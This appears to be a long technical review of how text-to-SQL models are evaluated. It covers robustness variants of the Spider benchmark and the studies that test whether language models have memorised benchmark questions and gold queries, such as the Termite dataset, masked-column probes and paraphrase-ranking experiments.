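RAT-SQL and similar parsers first look for words that occur in both the question and the schema, then pass these matches to the neural network as hints. For example, they match "courses" in a question to a table called `courses`. These hints are usually right in Spider, so a network trained on Spider learns to depend on them. If the question is rewritten to say "curriculum" instead of "courses", the parser finds no match for that word and the network gets no hint from it.

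Several results support this explanation. Gan and colleagues scored each part of the queries separately with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra items. On Spider-Syn, RAT-SQL's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.70 for the returned columns and from 0.82 to 0.55 for the grouping columns. It stayed at 0.98 for combining conditions with AND and OR, which involves no column names. The parser still captured much of the question's structure but identified the columns less reliably.

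They then repaired the match without retraining the parser. They gave each table and column a list of alternative names, and when one of these appeared in the question, it replaced the original name in the parser's input. Accuracy on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The lists contained the very synonyms used to build the test, so this helps diagnose the problem but is not a practical fix. Accuracy was 56.0% with synonyms that a program chose by word similarity.

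Deng and colleagues ran RAT-SQL with and without access to the contents of the database. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% on Spider to 62.1% on Spider-Realistic with the contents, and from 69.8% to 52.4% without them. A parser with access to the stored values can match "History" in a question to the column for departments even if the word "department" isn't in the question, so matches to stored values partly made up for the lost matches to column names.

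This is a clear case of overfitting to a benchmark without any leak, and it was fairly easy to reduce. When Gan and colleagues trained RAT-SQL on a version of the training split with synonyms, it scored 59.9% on Spider-Syn and lost only about 2 points on Spider. Some of that gain may come from learning particular synonyms, since 35% of the substitutions in the development questions also occur in the training questions.

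### Knowledge from the training examples

A parser built around word matching can be expected to fail when the words no longer match, so Gan, Chen and Purver (2021), in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, looked for failures on questions much closer to the training data. They left 270 of the 535 questions in Spider-DK (DK stands for domain knowledge) unchanged and edited the other 265 by hand so that each requires background knowledge, in most cases knowledge that Spider's training questions also require. They sometimes changed the gold query too, for example by adding the condition `abandoned_y = 1` for "abandoned dogs".

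They wanted to avoid knowledge that nobody could infer. To check the older datasets, they asked five computer science graduate students to write a query for "how many major cities are there?" from GeoQuery. All five failed, because GeoQuery defines a major city as one with more than 150,000 people. Spider-DK has five kinds of edits, which require less obscure knowledge. The accuracies below are for RAT-SQL with GAP, a version with different pretraining that did best on the edited questions.

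| Knowledge needed | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word stands for several columns | "name" means first name and last name | 7.9% |
| Simple inference | "from old to young" sorts dates of birth in ascending order | 20.0% |
| Another form of a stored value | "American" for `USA` | 53.4% |
| One word implies a yes-or-no condition | "accepted" means `decision = "yes"` | 9.1% |
| A column name looks like an SQL function | "max speed" is a column, not a maximum to compute | 42.4% |

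Overall, this parser got 27.1% of the edited questions right, compared with 98.4% of 125 questions from the training split that need the same kinds of knowledge. High accuracy on training examples is normal because a model can fit them one by one. But the large difference suggests that the parser fitted the training examples without learning the rules behind them.

For example, "from old to young" appears in Spider's training questions more often with an `age` column, where it means descending order, than with a date-of-birth column. A parser can learn to write `DESC` whenever the phrase appears, which puts the youngest first when the column holds dates of birth.

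The scores on the full set understate the failure. RAT-SQL with BERT fell by 32 points overall, but half of the questions had not changed. The entire loss came from the 265 that had, on which its score fell by about 65 points.

### Seventeen separate changes

A user's question can differ from an annotator's in more ways than synonyms, missing column names and background knowledge. *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides 17 test sets, each for a different kind of change, with about 15,000 pairs of original and altered examples in total. Three of the sets alter the database, nine alter the question, and five alter the query together with the matching words in the question.

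The researchers wanted to see how people without the schema would phrase questions, so they gave crowd workers a short description of the database and asked for five paraphrases of each of 100 Spider questions. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The researchers sorted these by the kind of wording that had changed and used them as examples for OPT, a 66-billion-parameter language model from Meta, which wrote 20 paraphrases per question. After automatic filtering, three annotators who knew SQL reviewed the remaining paraphrases and accepted 63% of them. On a sample that all three reviewed, their Fleiss kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

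The table shows some results for PICARD and for Codex, an early OpenAI coding model that was not fine-tuned on Spider. Each cell gives execution accuracy before and after the change.

| Change | PICARD | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Column renamed with a synonym | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 |
| Column name abbreviated | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 |
| Same facts stored differently, such as `age` as `birthyear` | 88.7 → 43.7 | 78.8 → 51.6 |
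| Column only implied, as in "which teachers" | 86.9 → 64.9 | 80.8 → 51.1 |
| Value reworded, such as "USA" as "US" | 72.5 → 53.0 | 72.1 → 59.9 |
| Paraphrase that keeps the words for columns, values and SQL operations | 79.6 → 78.3 | 76.6 → 69.7 |
| Number changed, such as "3 youngest" to "8 youngest" | 83.2 → 77.1 | 87.8 → 89.3 |
| Average of all 17 | 76.6 → 65.9 | 74.6 → 64.4 |

PICARD lost only 1.3 points on the control group, the paraphrases that keep the cue words. It could handle a new sentence structure as long as those words remained, which again suggests word matching. Changes to the query were also mostly harmless, although PICARD turned "8 youngest winners" into a condition that the winner's age is 8.

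Codex handled altered databases better than PICARD, probably because, as Chang and colleagues suggest, its training code from GitHub contained many schemas with abbreviated names. But its score fell more than PICARD's on altered questions, and it dropped 30 points when questions implied columns instead of naming them. Training on Spider therefore can't be the only reason that such questions are hard. Some of the drop must come from the questions themselves, or from tendencies that general models also have.

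Codex also lost 7 points on the control paraphrases. Chang and colleagues think that a model trained on comments in code may be less familiar with conversational phrasing. A model that had memorised some of Spider's questions from GitHub could show the same pattern, so these scores aren't enough to determine the cause.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent models do far better on the variants, and on Spider-Realistic the gap has nearly closed. The table gives execution accuracy. The two Qwen3 rows come from *Every Step Counts* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from *VCoT-SQL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026).

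| Model | Spider development | Realistic | Syn | DK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general model | 81.9 | 82.9 | 74.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo, general model | 83.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 | 71.8 |
| OmniSQL 7B, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 81.9 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| VCoT-SQL 7B, fine-tuned | 88.0 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before reinforcement learning | 85.6 | 82.5 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 90.3 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 81.5 |

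On Spider-Realistic these models score within about 4 points of their Spider score, and GPT-4o scores slightly higher. On Spider-Syn they are still 6 to 10 points lower, and on Spider-DK 9 to 12 points lower. *MARS-SQL* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, the newest general model with a published comparison here, scored 78.4% on Spider's test split and 66.9% on Spider-DK. GPT-4o scored 72.9% on Spider-DK in the same comparison, so a newer general model doesn't necessarily do better on it.

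The small fine-tuned model from *SQLoom* is the exception, losing at most 0.6 points on the three variants. Its training directly targets what these variants test. For each phrase in a question, such as "at least two", the model learns to prefer the correct SQL, `>= 2`, over incorrect SQL that it tends to confuse with it, such as `> 2`. The systems that *SQLoom* compares it with, which call a general model several times per question, lose 8.8 to 12.1 points on Spider-DK.

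Whether training helps more on Spider than on the variants depends on the kind of training. *SPFT-SQL* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for six open models before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The first row below comes from averaging those scores. The second row shows Qwen3-4B's gain from the reinforcement learning in the previous table.

| Training | Spider development | Realistic | Syn | DK |
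|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, mean of six models | +4.9 | +3.9 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B | +4.7 | +6.1 | +7.0 | +7.9 |

With supervised fine-tuning, about half of the gain on Spider carried over to Spider-Syn and about a third to Spider-DK. All six models gained less or lost more on both sets than on Spider, as one would expect if part of the gain came from learning Spider's phrasing.

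Reinforcement learning shows the opposite pattern. This may be partly because the model started at 85.6% on Spider and had less room to improve there. Dai and colleagues' system also runs trial queries and reads the results before it answers, so it can discover how a column stores its values. But the two rows come from different base models and set-ups, so they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general overfits less.

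### Harder or more ambiguous questions

A reworded question isolates the effect of wording only if a competent person would answer both versions the same way, which isn't always the case. In one Spider-Syn question about how many dogs female students raise, "dog pets" was changed to "puppy pets", but the gold query still counts all dogs. Because the database also stores each pet's age, a model could reasonably count only young dogs, and it would get no credit. Gan and colleagues say they guarantee that the gold query stays the same, but not that the meaning does.

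Spider-DK has similar cases. For "Show average attendance for all stadiums", the gold query lists the `average` column for every stadium, but a reader could reasonably interpret the question as a request for a single overall figure. Chang and colleagues give an example of a reworded value that changes "Find all airlines that have at least 10 flights" into a request for the number of such airlines, which needs a different query.

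Chang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the clarity of the generated questions, which averaged 2.6 out of 3, compared with 2.7 for Spider's originals. These ratings show that the questions are readable, but not that the gold query is still the right answer. Having people who know SQL answer both versions of each question would be a better check. Without such a human score, it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap on Spider-Syn and Spider-DK a perfect model could close.

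Hand-made variants also test only the weaknesses their designers thought of. *SQLSpace* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that these variants can miss problems that arise only when several properties of a question occur together.

### Shared labels and shared databases

Variants of Spider inherit the faults in its gold queries. Many questions ask for a top item, such as the youngest student, and the gold query returns one row even if several students tie. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, found that ties of various kinds could affect 22.6% of the gold queries in Spider's development split and 23.9% of those in Spider-DK. Spider-Syn has the same problem because it uses Spider's queries.

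They also manually reviewed the development questions that two leading systems had failed. They judged 87% of one system's queries that had been marked wrong to be correct, and 33% of the gold queries to be incorrect.

When a label is wrong, a model often loses the point on both the original and the altered question, so bad labels affect the gap between the two scores less than the scores themselves. The bigger problem is that models also gain points on the variants by following habits learned from Spider's annotators, such as returning a single row when there is a tie. A model with no gap on Spider-Syn can handle synonyms, but it could still do badly on a database from another source.

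The variants also stop being independent tests once a developer trains on Spider's development split, as Snowflake did for Arctic-Text2SQL-R1. The training data then includes the databases and most of the gold queries, and only the wording of the questions is new. Spider-Syn, Spider-Realistic and Spider-DK have been public for about five years, so the pretraining data of newer models may also include the altered questions.

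A model that never trained on the variants may still benefit from having memorised the originals. If it has seen "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" with its gold query, it may still recall the answer when one word is changed. This weakens some researchers' argument that GPT-3.5's small drop on Spider-Realistic is evidence against memorisation. The machine paraphrases of Safarzadeh and colleagues are a stricter test because they move further from the original syntax in ten steps.

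## GPT-3.5 on Spider and on the unpublished Termite set

Researchers could rule out leaked answers for older parsers, whose training data was public, but they can rarely do so for general language models. The question came up early with Codex, which OpenAI trained on code from GitHub, where Spider's development questions and gold queries were also available. Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022) concluded in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* that Codex had not memorised them. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL* that contamination had inflated the scores of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-3.5.

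### Why Codex did not seem to have memorised Spider

Rajkumar and colleagues ran Codex on Spider's development split and on Spider-Realistic, whose questions mostly avoid naming columns. They varied how much information about the database they put in the prompt. The table shows execution accuracy for the largest Codex model. A foreign key is a declaration that a column in one table refers to a column in another.

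| Prompt | Spider development | Spider-Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Plus table and column names | 56.8% | 51.8% |
| Plus column types and foreign keys | 59.9% | 52.2% |
| Plus three rows from each table | 67.0% | 60.2% |

The most direct check was to give Codex passages copied from the GitHub file. It did not continue them with the file's text. The question-only prompt, which resembles that file most closely, scored 8.3%. Some of those answers need no memory, since anyone can guess that "What is the number of continents?" means counting the rows of a table called `continents`. Spider's annotators also abbreviated table names to `T1`, `T2` and so on in the gold queries, but Codex never did.

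The error analysis in the same paper also suggests that Codex was not reciting gold queries. Rajkumar and colleagues examined 100 valid queries that the scorer had rejected and judged 31 of them acceptable. In 17 of those, Codex had returned an extra column, chosen a different column from the one the annotators usually chose, or treated ties differently, whereas recited queries would have followed the annotators' habits.

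All this is fairly strong evidence that Codex was not reproducing memorized answers. Two of their other arguments are weaker. One is that most of Codex's accuracy came from the schema in the prompt, which the GitHub file does not contain. But the question-only prompt did not name the database. Adding the schema raised accuracy from 8% to 57%, which could be because it gave Codex the information needed to write the query, or equally because it prompted recall of queries Codex had seen for that schema.

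They also argue that memorisation can't explain the scores on Spider-Realistic, because that set was not on GitHub. But its databases and gold queries come from Spider, so memorising Spider could still help.

None of these checks tests whether a model knows the databases themselves. Codex could bring in facts from pretraining that the question did not supply. When asked for the city and country of "the Alton airport", it searched for Alton's real airport code, `ALN`, instead of the name. General knowledge is enough to explain that answer, but for a database Codex had seen before, such facts could also include column names, stored values and the links between tables.

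### A test set behind a password

Ranaldi and colleagues wanted a test set that no model could have seen in any form. They distrusted both hidden test sets and new datasets built from Kaggle or Wikipedia, because the underlying tables may be years older than the questions. So they wrote ten databases by hand, with 202 questions and gold queries, and called the result Termite, for "Text-to-SQL Repository Made Invisible to Engines".

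They modelled it on Spider's development split:

| | Spider development | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 20 | 10 |
| Questions | 1,034 | 202 |
| Tables per database | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Columns per table | 5.46 | 5.56 |
| Foreign keys per column | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Share of column names that are compounds | 63% | 51% |
| Share of column names that are abbreviations | 10% | 12% |

The questions are direct and require no knowledge beyond the schema. Each database has about five questions at each of Spider's four difficulty levels. Easy queries use one table, and medium ones add a join or an aggregation such as a count. Hard queries combine more of these, and extra-hard ones may contain nested queries or set operations such as `UNION`.

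Ranaldi and colleagues encrypted the Termite files and printed the password in their paper. Any researcher can open them, but a program that collects web text for training data will normally get only the encrypted versions. This protects against accidental use in training, but it does not stop a developer who wants the data, and it stops working once somebody posts an unlocked copy.

Testing GPT-3.5 on Termite also exposed part of the test set, because Ranaldi and colleagues sent its schemas, rows and questions to OpenAI's servers. They did not send the gold queries. Rajkumar and colleagues had decided against using Spider's hidden test split because OpenAI might have trained later models on whatever they sent.

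### Checking that Termite is no harder

A lower score on Termite would be weak evidence of contamination if its questions were harder than Spider's, so Ranaldi and colleagues tested ten people who knew SQL on both datasets. Six were master's students in computer science and the others had graduated. Each answered 40 multiple-choice items, 20 drawn at random from each dataset. An item showed a diagram of the database, a question and three queries. One wrong option was an altered copy of the correct query, and the other was the query elsewhere in the same dataset that shared the most words with it.

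The annotators chose correctly 91% of the time on Spider and 94% on Termite. Ranaldi and colleagues concluded that the two sets are equally hard.

This test is not enough to support that conclusion. Recognising the right query among three is much easier than writing it, and scores above 90% leave little room for a difference to appear. With twenty questions per dataset, each difficulty level has only about five, too few to compare the levels separately.

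The wrong options may also have been more tempting for Spider than for Termite. The most similar other query came from a pool of about 1,000 for Spider and about 200 for Termite, and a larger pool usually contains a closer match. This would have made the Spider items slightly harder and could have hidden some extra difficulty in Termite.

Termite may also differ from Spider in language. At least six of its databases have Italian names, such as `farmacia` and `recensioni` (reviews), and a later benchmark uses Termite with questions in Italian. Ranaldi and colleagues do not list language among the properties they matched. If part of GPT-3.5's input was in Italian, that alone could have lowered its scores.

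### Filling in masked column names

Their test for prior exposure starts from a database dump, a text file of SQL statements that recreates the database. Spider is distributed with such files, so a model may have trained on them. The test has three steps:

1. Delete the statements that insert data, leaving only the definitions of the tables.
2. Replace a quarter of the column names in each table with a mask marker.
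3. Ask GPT-3.5 to fill in the missing names, and count the share that exactly match the originals.

GPT-3.5 restored an average of 33.42% of the names across Spider's databases and 13.21% across Termite's. It scored 100% on two Spider databases, while its best score on a Termite database was 44%.

GPT-3.5's scores vary so much between databases that the gap between Spider and Termite is less certain than it looks. The standard deviation is 33 points across Spider's databases and 19 across Termite's. If each database counts as one observation, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 9.6 points, so it is roughly two standard errors wide. Without the two perfect scores, the gap shrinks to 12 points, or about one and a half standard errors.

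One of the perfect scores is on `network_1`, a very small database. One of its tables lists high-school students, with the columns `ID`, `name` and `grade`. Two others link pairs of students, one with the columns `student_id` and `friend_id` and the other with `student_id` and `liked_id`. Masking a quarter of the columns hides about one per table. If the friendship table keeps `friend_id`, `student_id` is a good guess for the missing column, even for a model that has never seen the database.

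Ranaldi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can infer some names from the rest of the schema, and they use Termite to show how often that happens. This comparison works only if Termite's names are as predictable as Spider's. They matched the shares of compounds and abbreviations in the two sets, but names like `name` or `age` are easy to guess for other reasons. A better control would have been to ask people, or a model that had certainly never seen Spider, to fill in the same blanks.

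A low score also doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen a database. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) applied four similar reconstruction tests to well-known datasets. Every model scored close to zero on the Titanic passenger list and the "adult" census data, two of the most widely copied tables in machine learning. GPT-3.5 restored none of the masked names in six Spider databases, but it may still have trained on all six.

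### Accuracy with and without the links between tables

Ranaldi and colleagues then measured how well GPT-3.5 wrote queries. They sent it the full dump, had it describe the database, and asked for one query at a time, with no examples. They included the same dump and description before every question about that database. They scored the queries with test-suite accuracy, which compares results on many databases. Three annotators judged the 3% of queries that the software could not run.

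They repeated every test after removing the foreign keys and all the data rows but keeping the column names, a step they call adversarial table disconnection. If a model had memorized a database in training, it could fill in the missing links between tables, so removing them should barely lower its accuracy. On an unfamiliar database, it would have to infer them.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over databases, with the standard deviation across databases after the ± sign.

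| Difficulty | Spider, full dump | Termite, full dump | Spider, disconnected | Termite, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1 ± 11.7 | 74.0 ± 21.2 | 91.1 ± 10.3 | 62.0 ± 19.9 |
| Medium | 77.2 ± 16.4 | 67.1 ± 24.8 | 72.7 ± 23.6 | 63.7 ± 16.0 |
| Hard | 48.8 ± 23.2 | 28.3 ± 23.8 | 48.7 ± 28.8 | 22.7 ± 22.2 |
| Extra-hard | 30.9 ± 23.8 | 31.1 ± 24.5 | 29.0 ± 19.3 | 29.0 ± 17.0 |

With the full dumps, GPT-3.5 scored lower on Termite than on Spider, by 16 points on easy questions, 10 on medium ones and 20 on hard ones. The easy and hard gaps are each a little over two standard errors, and the medium gap is about one.

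GPT-3.5 shows no gap between Spider and Termite on the extra-hard questions. This counts against the idea that it had memorised gold queries, because memorisation should help most with the queries that are hardest to compose. However, the estimate is rough, and a true gap of 15 points could have gone unnoticed.

The effect of removing the links is even less consistent. Results on easy and hard questions fit the prediction. On easy questions, accuracy fell by 12 points on Termite and rose by 1 on Spider, and on hard questions it fell by 5.7 points on Termite and 0.1 on Spider. On medium questions, accuracy fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite (4.5 points against 3.4), and on extra-hard questions it fell by about 2 points on both.

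The 12-point fall on easy questions comes from the missing rows or from chance. The missing foreign keys can't explain it, because easy queries, by Spider's definition, use only one table. Rows show how a column stores its values, for example whether a country appears as `USA` or `United States`, and Termite's easy questions may depend on that more than Spider's do. The counts are also small. With five easy questions per database, 12 points is a net loss of six questions out of 50, spread over four databases.

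Hard questions use several tables, so they are the proper test of the idea. But GPT-3.5 scored the same on seven of the ten Termite databases after they lost their links and rows. Its score fell from 67% to 0% on the art gallery database and from 40% to 0% on the coronavirus database, but rose from 0% to 50% on the reviews database. Each score is based on only a few questions, and the average fall of 5.7 points is smaller than its standard error of about 9.6.

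Even a clear difference would have had an explanation other than contamination. In Spider's database of students and their pets, the table of students and the table that links them to pets both have a column called `stuid`, so a model can tell how to join them without a foreign key. If Spider's column names reveal such links more often than Termite's do, removing the keys will hurt performance less on Spider, regardless of what the model has seen.

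### Did familiar schemas go with better queries?

Ranaldi and colleagues report GPT-3.5's query accuracy and its success at restoring masked column names for 19 of Spider's 20 databases, but they do not compare the two. If familiarity with a schema raised accuracy, GPT-3.5 should have written better queries for the databases whose masked columns it could restore. The table compares its accuracy on the nine databases where it restored at least 40% of the names with its accuracy on the six where it restored none. Each figure is the accuracy with the full dump, averaged over the databases that have questions at that difficulty level.

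| Difficulty | At least 40% restored | None restored |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 89% |
| Medium | 79% | 80% |
| Hard | 52% | 51% |
| Extra-hard | 50% | 13% |

The two groups are almost equal at the first three levels. This suggests that whatever the masked-column test measures did not cause the gaps between Spider and Termite on easy and hard questions.

The extra-hard questions differ, with 50% in seven databases against 13% in four. A model that had memorized some of Spider's complex queries could produce this gap. So could a difference in the databases, because a small schema with predictable names makes it easier both to fill in a column and to write a long query. This is also only one striking result out of four comparisons, on just eleven databases, so it is worth following up but not yet reliable.

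### How much the Termite results establish

Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason text-to-SQL scores overstate GPT-3.5's ability, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. Some of Spider's schemas were probably in GPT-3.5's training data, and the model did worse on Termite, a small new test set that people found no harder than Spider in a multiple-choice format. They give little evidence that contamination caused the lower score.

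Safarzadeh and colleagues later summarised the results as a sign that Spider scores may partly reflect sample-level contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test items themselves. The masked-column test cannot show this because it uses no questions or gold queries. GPT-3.5 could also have learned the schemas elsewhere, since many of Spider's databases came from older sources.

The biggest weakness is that the main experiments used only GPT-3.5. Ranaldi and colleagues mention small pilot runs in which GPT-4 also seemed affected, but give no figures. With several models, including some that could not have trained on Spider, they could have estimated how much harder Termite is and subtracted that from the gap. With one model, the gap of 10 to 20 points could be due to contamination, Termite's difficulty, or any mixture of the two.

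### Termite and the same probes on later models

Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) have since included Termite in a large Italian-language benchmark and tested four open models on it, in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*. Llama 3.1 70B answered 45.6% of the Termite questions correctly, ANITA-8B 37.6%, Llama 3.1 8B 36.1% and Minerva-7B 4.0%. Apart from Minerva, the models mostly wrote valid SQL that returned the wrong result.

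These scores show that Termite was still hard for open models of that generation when the questions were in Italian. They aren't evidence for or against contamination, because the benchmark has no matching run on Spider. Scores for single databases are unreliable because each database has only about 20 questions. For example, Llama 3.1 70B scored 26.1% on the gallery database, while the much smaller ANITA scored 43.5%.

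Some of the team behind Termite have applied the probing idea to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025) test directly what a model knows, because they consider it infeasible to build an uncontaminated copy of something so large and so tied to real-world facts. GPT-4 gave the correct identifier for 74% of the 39 most common entities in one Wikidata sample, and for 48% of the 161 less common ones. The researchers then check, question by question, whether a model that knows the facts behind a query also writes the query correctly, which would have helped with Termite too.

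In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the question-only test from 2022. They were using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as one part of a text-to-SQL system and wanted to know whether they could trust its benchmark scores. They gave it a question and the name of the database, with no schema and no access to the data. They also took 100 questions from each dataset, cut each question in half, and asked Opus to complete it, with and without naming the dataset.

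| | Spider-Realistic | KaggleDBQA | BIRD, training questions | BIRD, development questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 508 | 185 | 348 | 500 |
| Correct result without the schema | 94.7% | 79.5% | 79.3% | 86.2% |
| Gold query reproduced word for word | 92.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% | 58.4% |
| Correct result with database access | 92.7% | 76.2% | 80.2% | not tested |
| Half-questions completed exactly, dataset named | 22 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 77 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
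| Half-questions completed exactly, dataset not named | 16 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Codex scored 4.5% on Spider-Realistic from the question alone, while Opus scored 94.7%, slightly more than when it was also given the database. Guessing can't account for Opus's score. Memon and colleagues ignored differences in spacing, capital letters and quotation marks when they compared queries, but the matches included the annotators' table abbreviations, which Codex never used. The new prompt included the database name, which makes recall easier. Even so, the result suggests that the question-only test can reveal memorised answers, which makes Codex's low score in 2022 more convincing evidence against memorisation. It also means that the 2022 verdict does not carry over to current models.

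Opus gave exact completions for 8 of the 100 halved BIRD training questions when the prompt did not name the dataset and for 77 when it did. A probe that never names the dataset could therefore miss most of what a model has memorised.

Older open models seem to have memorised much less. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that 4.2% to 5.6% of the answers from models released in 2024 matched BIRD's gold queries exactly. The models answered normally with the schema in the prompt, and the test did not specifically try to draw out memorised text. The nearest figure for Opus is 20.9%, the share of its answers on BIRD's development split that matched the gold query when it had database access.

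Memon and colleagues used a stronger version of table disconnection to test whether a model relies on answers it has memorised. A different language model reworded the questions and renamed every table and column in eight BIRD databases, so that old and new names shared no word of three or more letters. On 177 questions that a smaller local model had been unsure about, the Opus agent scored 72.9% with the new names and 72.3% with the originals. It could explore the database and run trial queries, so it apparently did not need to remember the names. However, renaming leaves the structure of the gold queries intact, and Opus could still have recalled that structure.

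They also had the same model write new questions about eight databases of public data from after Opus's training cutoff, and kept 227 of them after automated checks. Working alone, Opus answered 97.4% correctly. It could not have memorised those answers, but the questions often name the relevant columns or codes, which makes them easier than BIRD's. The high score shows that Opus can write correct queries for databases it has never seen, but not how much its BIRD scores depend on memory.

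## Paraphrased questions across four benchmarks of different age

If a model has memorised a benchmark's questions, rewording them should lower its score. The drop should be larger on older benchmarks, which have had more time to spread into training data. Safarzadeh and colleagues tested both predictions with SPENCE, a procedure that writes ten paraphrases of each question and ranks them by how much their grammar differs from the original's. They applied it to the development splits of Spider (released in September 2018), SParC (June 2019), CoSQL (October 2019) and BIRD (May 2023).

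SParC and CoSQL consist of conversations. A SParC user might ask for the ID of the most recent customer and then "What is their name?", so a model needs the earlier question to answer the later one. CoSQL adds replies from an expert, who can ask the user to clarify. In both, Safarzadeh and colleagues paraphrased only the last question of each conversation.

### Writing and ranking the paraphrases

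GPT-5 writes the paraphrases from a prompt containing the schema, the gold query, and an instruction to write ten differently worded questions that describe what the query returns. An overview in the paper also lists the benchmark's own question as an input, but the printed prompt doesn't include it. GPT-5 therefore seems to have written new questions from the gold query instead of rewording the benchmark's, which matters for the BIRD results below.

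A program then parses each question into a dependency tree, in which every word hangs from the word it belongs to grammatically. The tree edit distance between two questions is the smallest number of steps that turns one tree into the other, where each step inserts, deletes or replaces one word. Safarzadeh and colleagues illustrate it with "How many singers do we have?" and "How many singers are recorded in the database?":

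```
have                    recorded
├─ singers              ├─ singers
│  └─ many              │  └─ many
│     └─ how            │     └─ how
├─ do                   ├─ are
├─ we                   ├─ in
└─ ?                    │  └─ database
                        │     └─ the
                        └─ ?
```

The first tree can be turned into the second in five steps, by replacing "have" with "recorded", "do" with "are" and "we" with "in", then inserting "database" and "the". Fewer steps would not be enough, because five of the nine items in the second tree do not occur in the first. If every step counts as 1, the distance is 5.

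The paraphrase closest to the original gets rank 1 and the most distant gets rank 10. A language model then scores the paraphrases for similarity of meaning, and the researchers filter them using a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. The ranks are relative, so even a rank 1 paraphrase can be a substantial rewrite. For one BIRD question about schools, the length-adjusted distances run from 0.44 at rank 1 to 0.64 at rank 10.

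Six general models answered the questions: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, LLaMA 3.1 405B, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. At each rank, Safarzadeh and colleagues subtracted each model's accuracy on the original questions from its accuracy on their paraphrases. The comparison is paired, but the set of questions changes from rank to rank because the filter leaves some questions, more often short ones, without a paraphrase at some ranks. In one Spider example, the filter kept only four of the ten paraphrases. The changing set of questions could account for some of the slope.

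### Kendall's tau and the results by benchmark

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how consistently accuracy falls as the rank rises. It compares every pair of ranks and counts the pairs in which accuracy is better at the higher rank and those in which it is worse:

τ = (better pairs − worse pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the changes in accuracy at ranks 1 to 4 are −2, −1, −5 and −8 points. Of the six pairs of ranks, the drop is smaller at the higher-numbered rank in one (ranks 1 and 2) and larger in the other five, so τ = (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. If the drop grew at every step, τ would be −1, and a value near 0 means there is no consistent trend.

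| Benchmark | Where the decline begins | τ across the six models | Lowest and highest ends of the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | rank 1 | −0.96 to −0.78 | −1.00 and −0.35 |
| SParC | rank 4 | −0.87 to −0.64 | −1.00 and −0.30 |
| CoSQL | about rank 6 | −0.78 to −0.64 | −1.00 and −0.16 |
| BIRD | no clear decline | −0.47 to −0.11 | −0.88 and 0.53 |

On Spider, every model lost more than 10 to 15 points by ranks 8 to 10. Some models lost as much on SParC, but only after holding steady or improving slightly over the first three ranks. On CoSQL, models gained slightly at first and then declined less than on Spider. On BIRD, the differences stayed near zero, with slight gains at first and a few small drops later.

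The τ values make these results look more precise than they are. τ ignores the size of a change, so losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 points would give the same −0.67 as the example above. The intervals come from resampling the ten ranks, not the questions, 100 times. For LLaMA 3.1 405B on Spider at ranks 3 to 10, the interval runs from −1.00 to −1.00 because eight values in perfect order stay in order in every resample.

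BIRD also differs less from the other benchmarks in τ than in points lost. All six of its τ values are negative, and its interval overlaps CoSQL's for every model. Without ranks 1 and 2, GPT-4o-mini has a τ of −0.64 on both benchmarks. The small losses on BIRD are better evidence than τ that it differs from the others.

### The argument for contamination

Safarzadeh and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that models have had more exposure to older benchmarks. In the abstract in the ACL 2026 proceedings, they say that BIRD appears "largely uncontaminated". Elsewhere they are more careful, calling the age trend correlational and noting that older benchmarks may also differ in difficulty and annotation style.

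The paper's main argument is that a general weakness with paraphrases would lower scores by similar amounts on all four benchmarks. BIRD has the most complex databases and queries of the four, yet its scores hardly changed.

They also checked several other explanations. Distant paraphrases were about as long as close ones. Two of the models showed the same trends when run with no randomness in their output. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy still fell with rank among paraphrases that shared a similar proportion of words with the original. This last check is fairly coarse because it used only two wide bands, 0–20% and 20–40% overlap, and overlap can still fall with rank inside a band.

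Changing the paraphrase writer had a larger effect than they suggest. When they replaced GPT-5 with LLaMA-4 Maverick and tested three models on Spider, accuracy again fell steadily with rank. But at rank 10 the models had lost only 6 to 8 points (GPT-OSS-20B fell from 77.1% to 69.1%), compared with more than 10 points with GPT-5's paraphrases. A good part of the drop in accuracy apparently depends on using GPT-5 to write the paraphrases.

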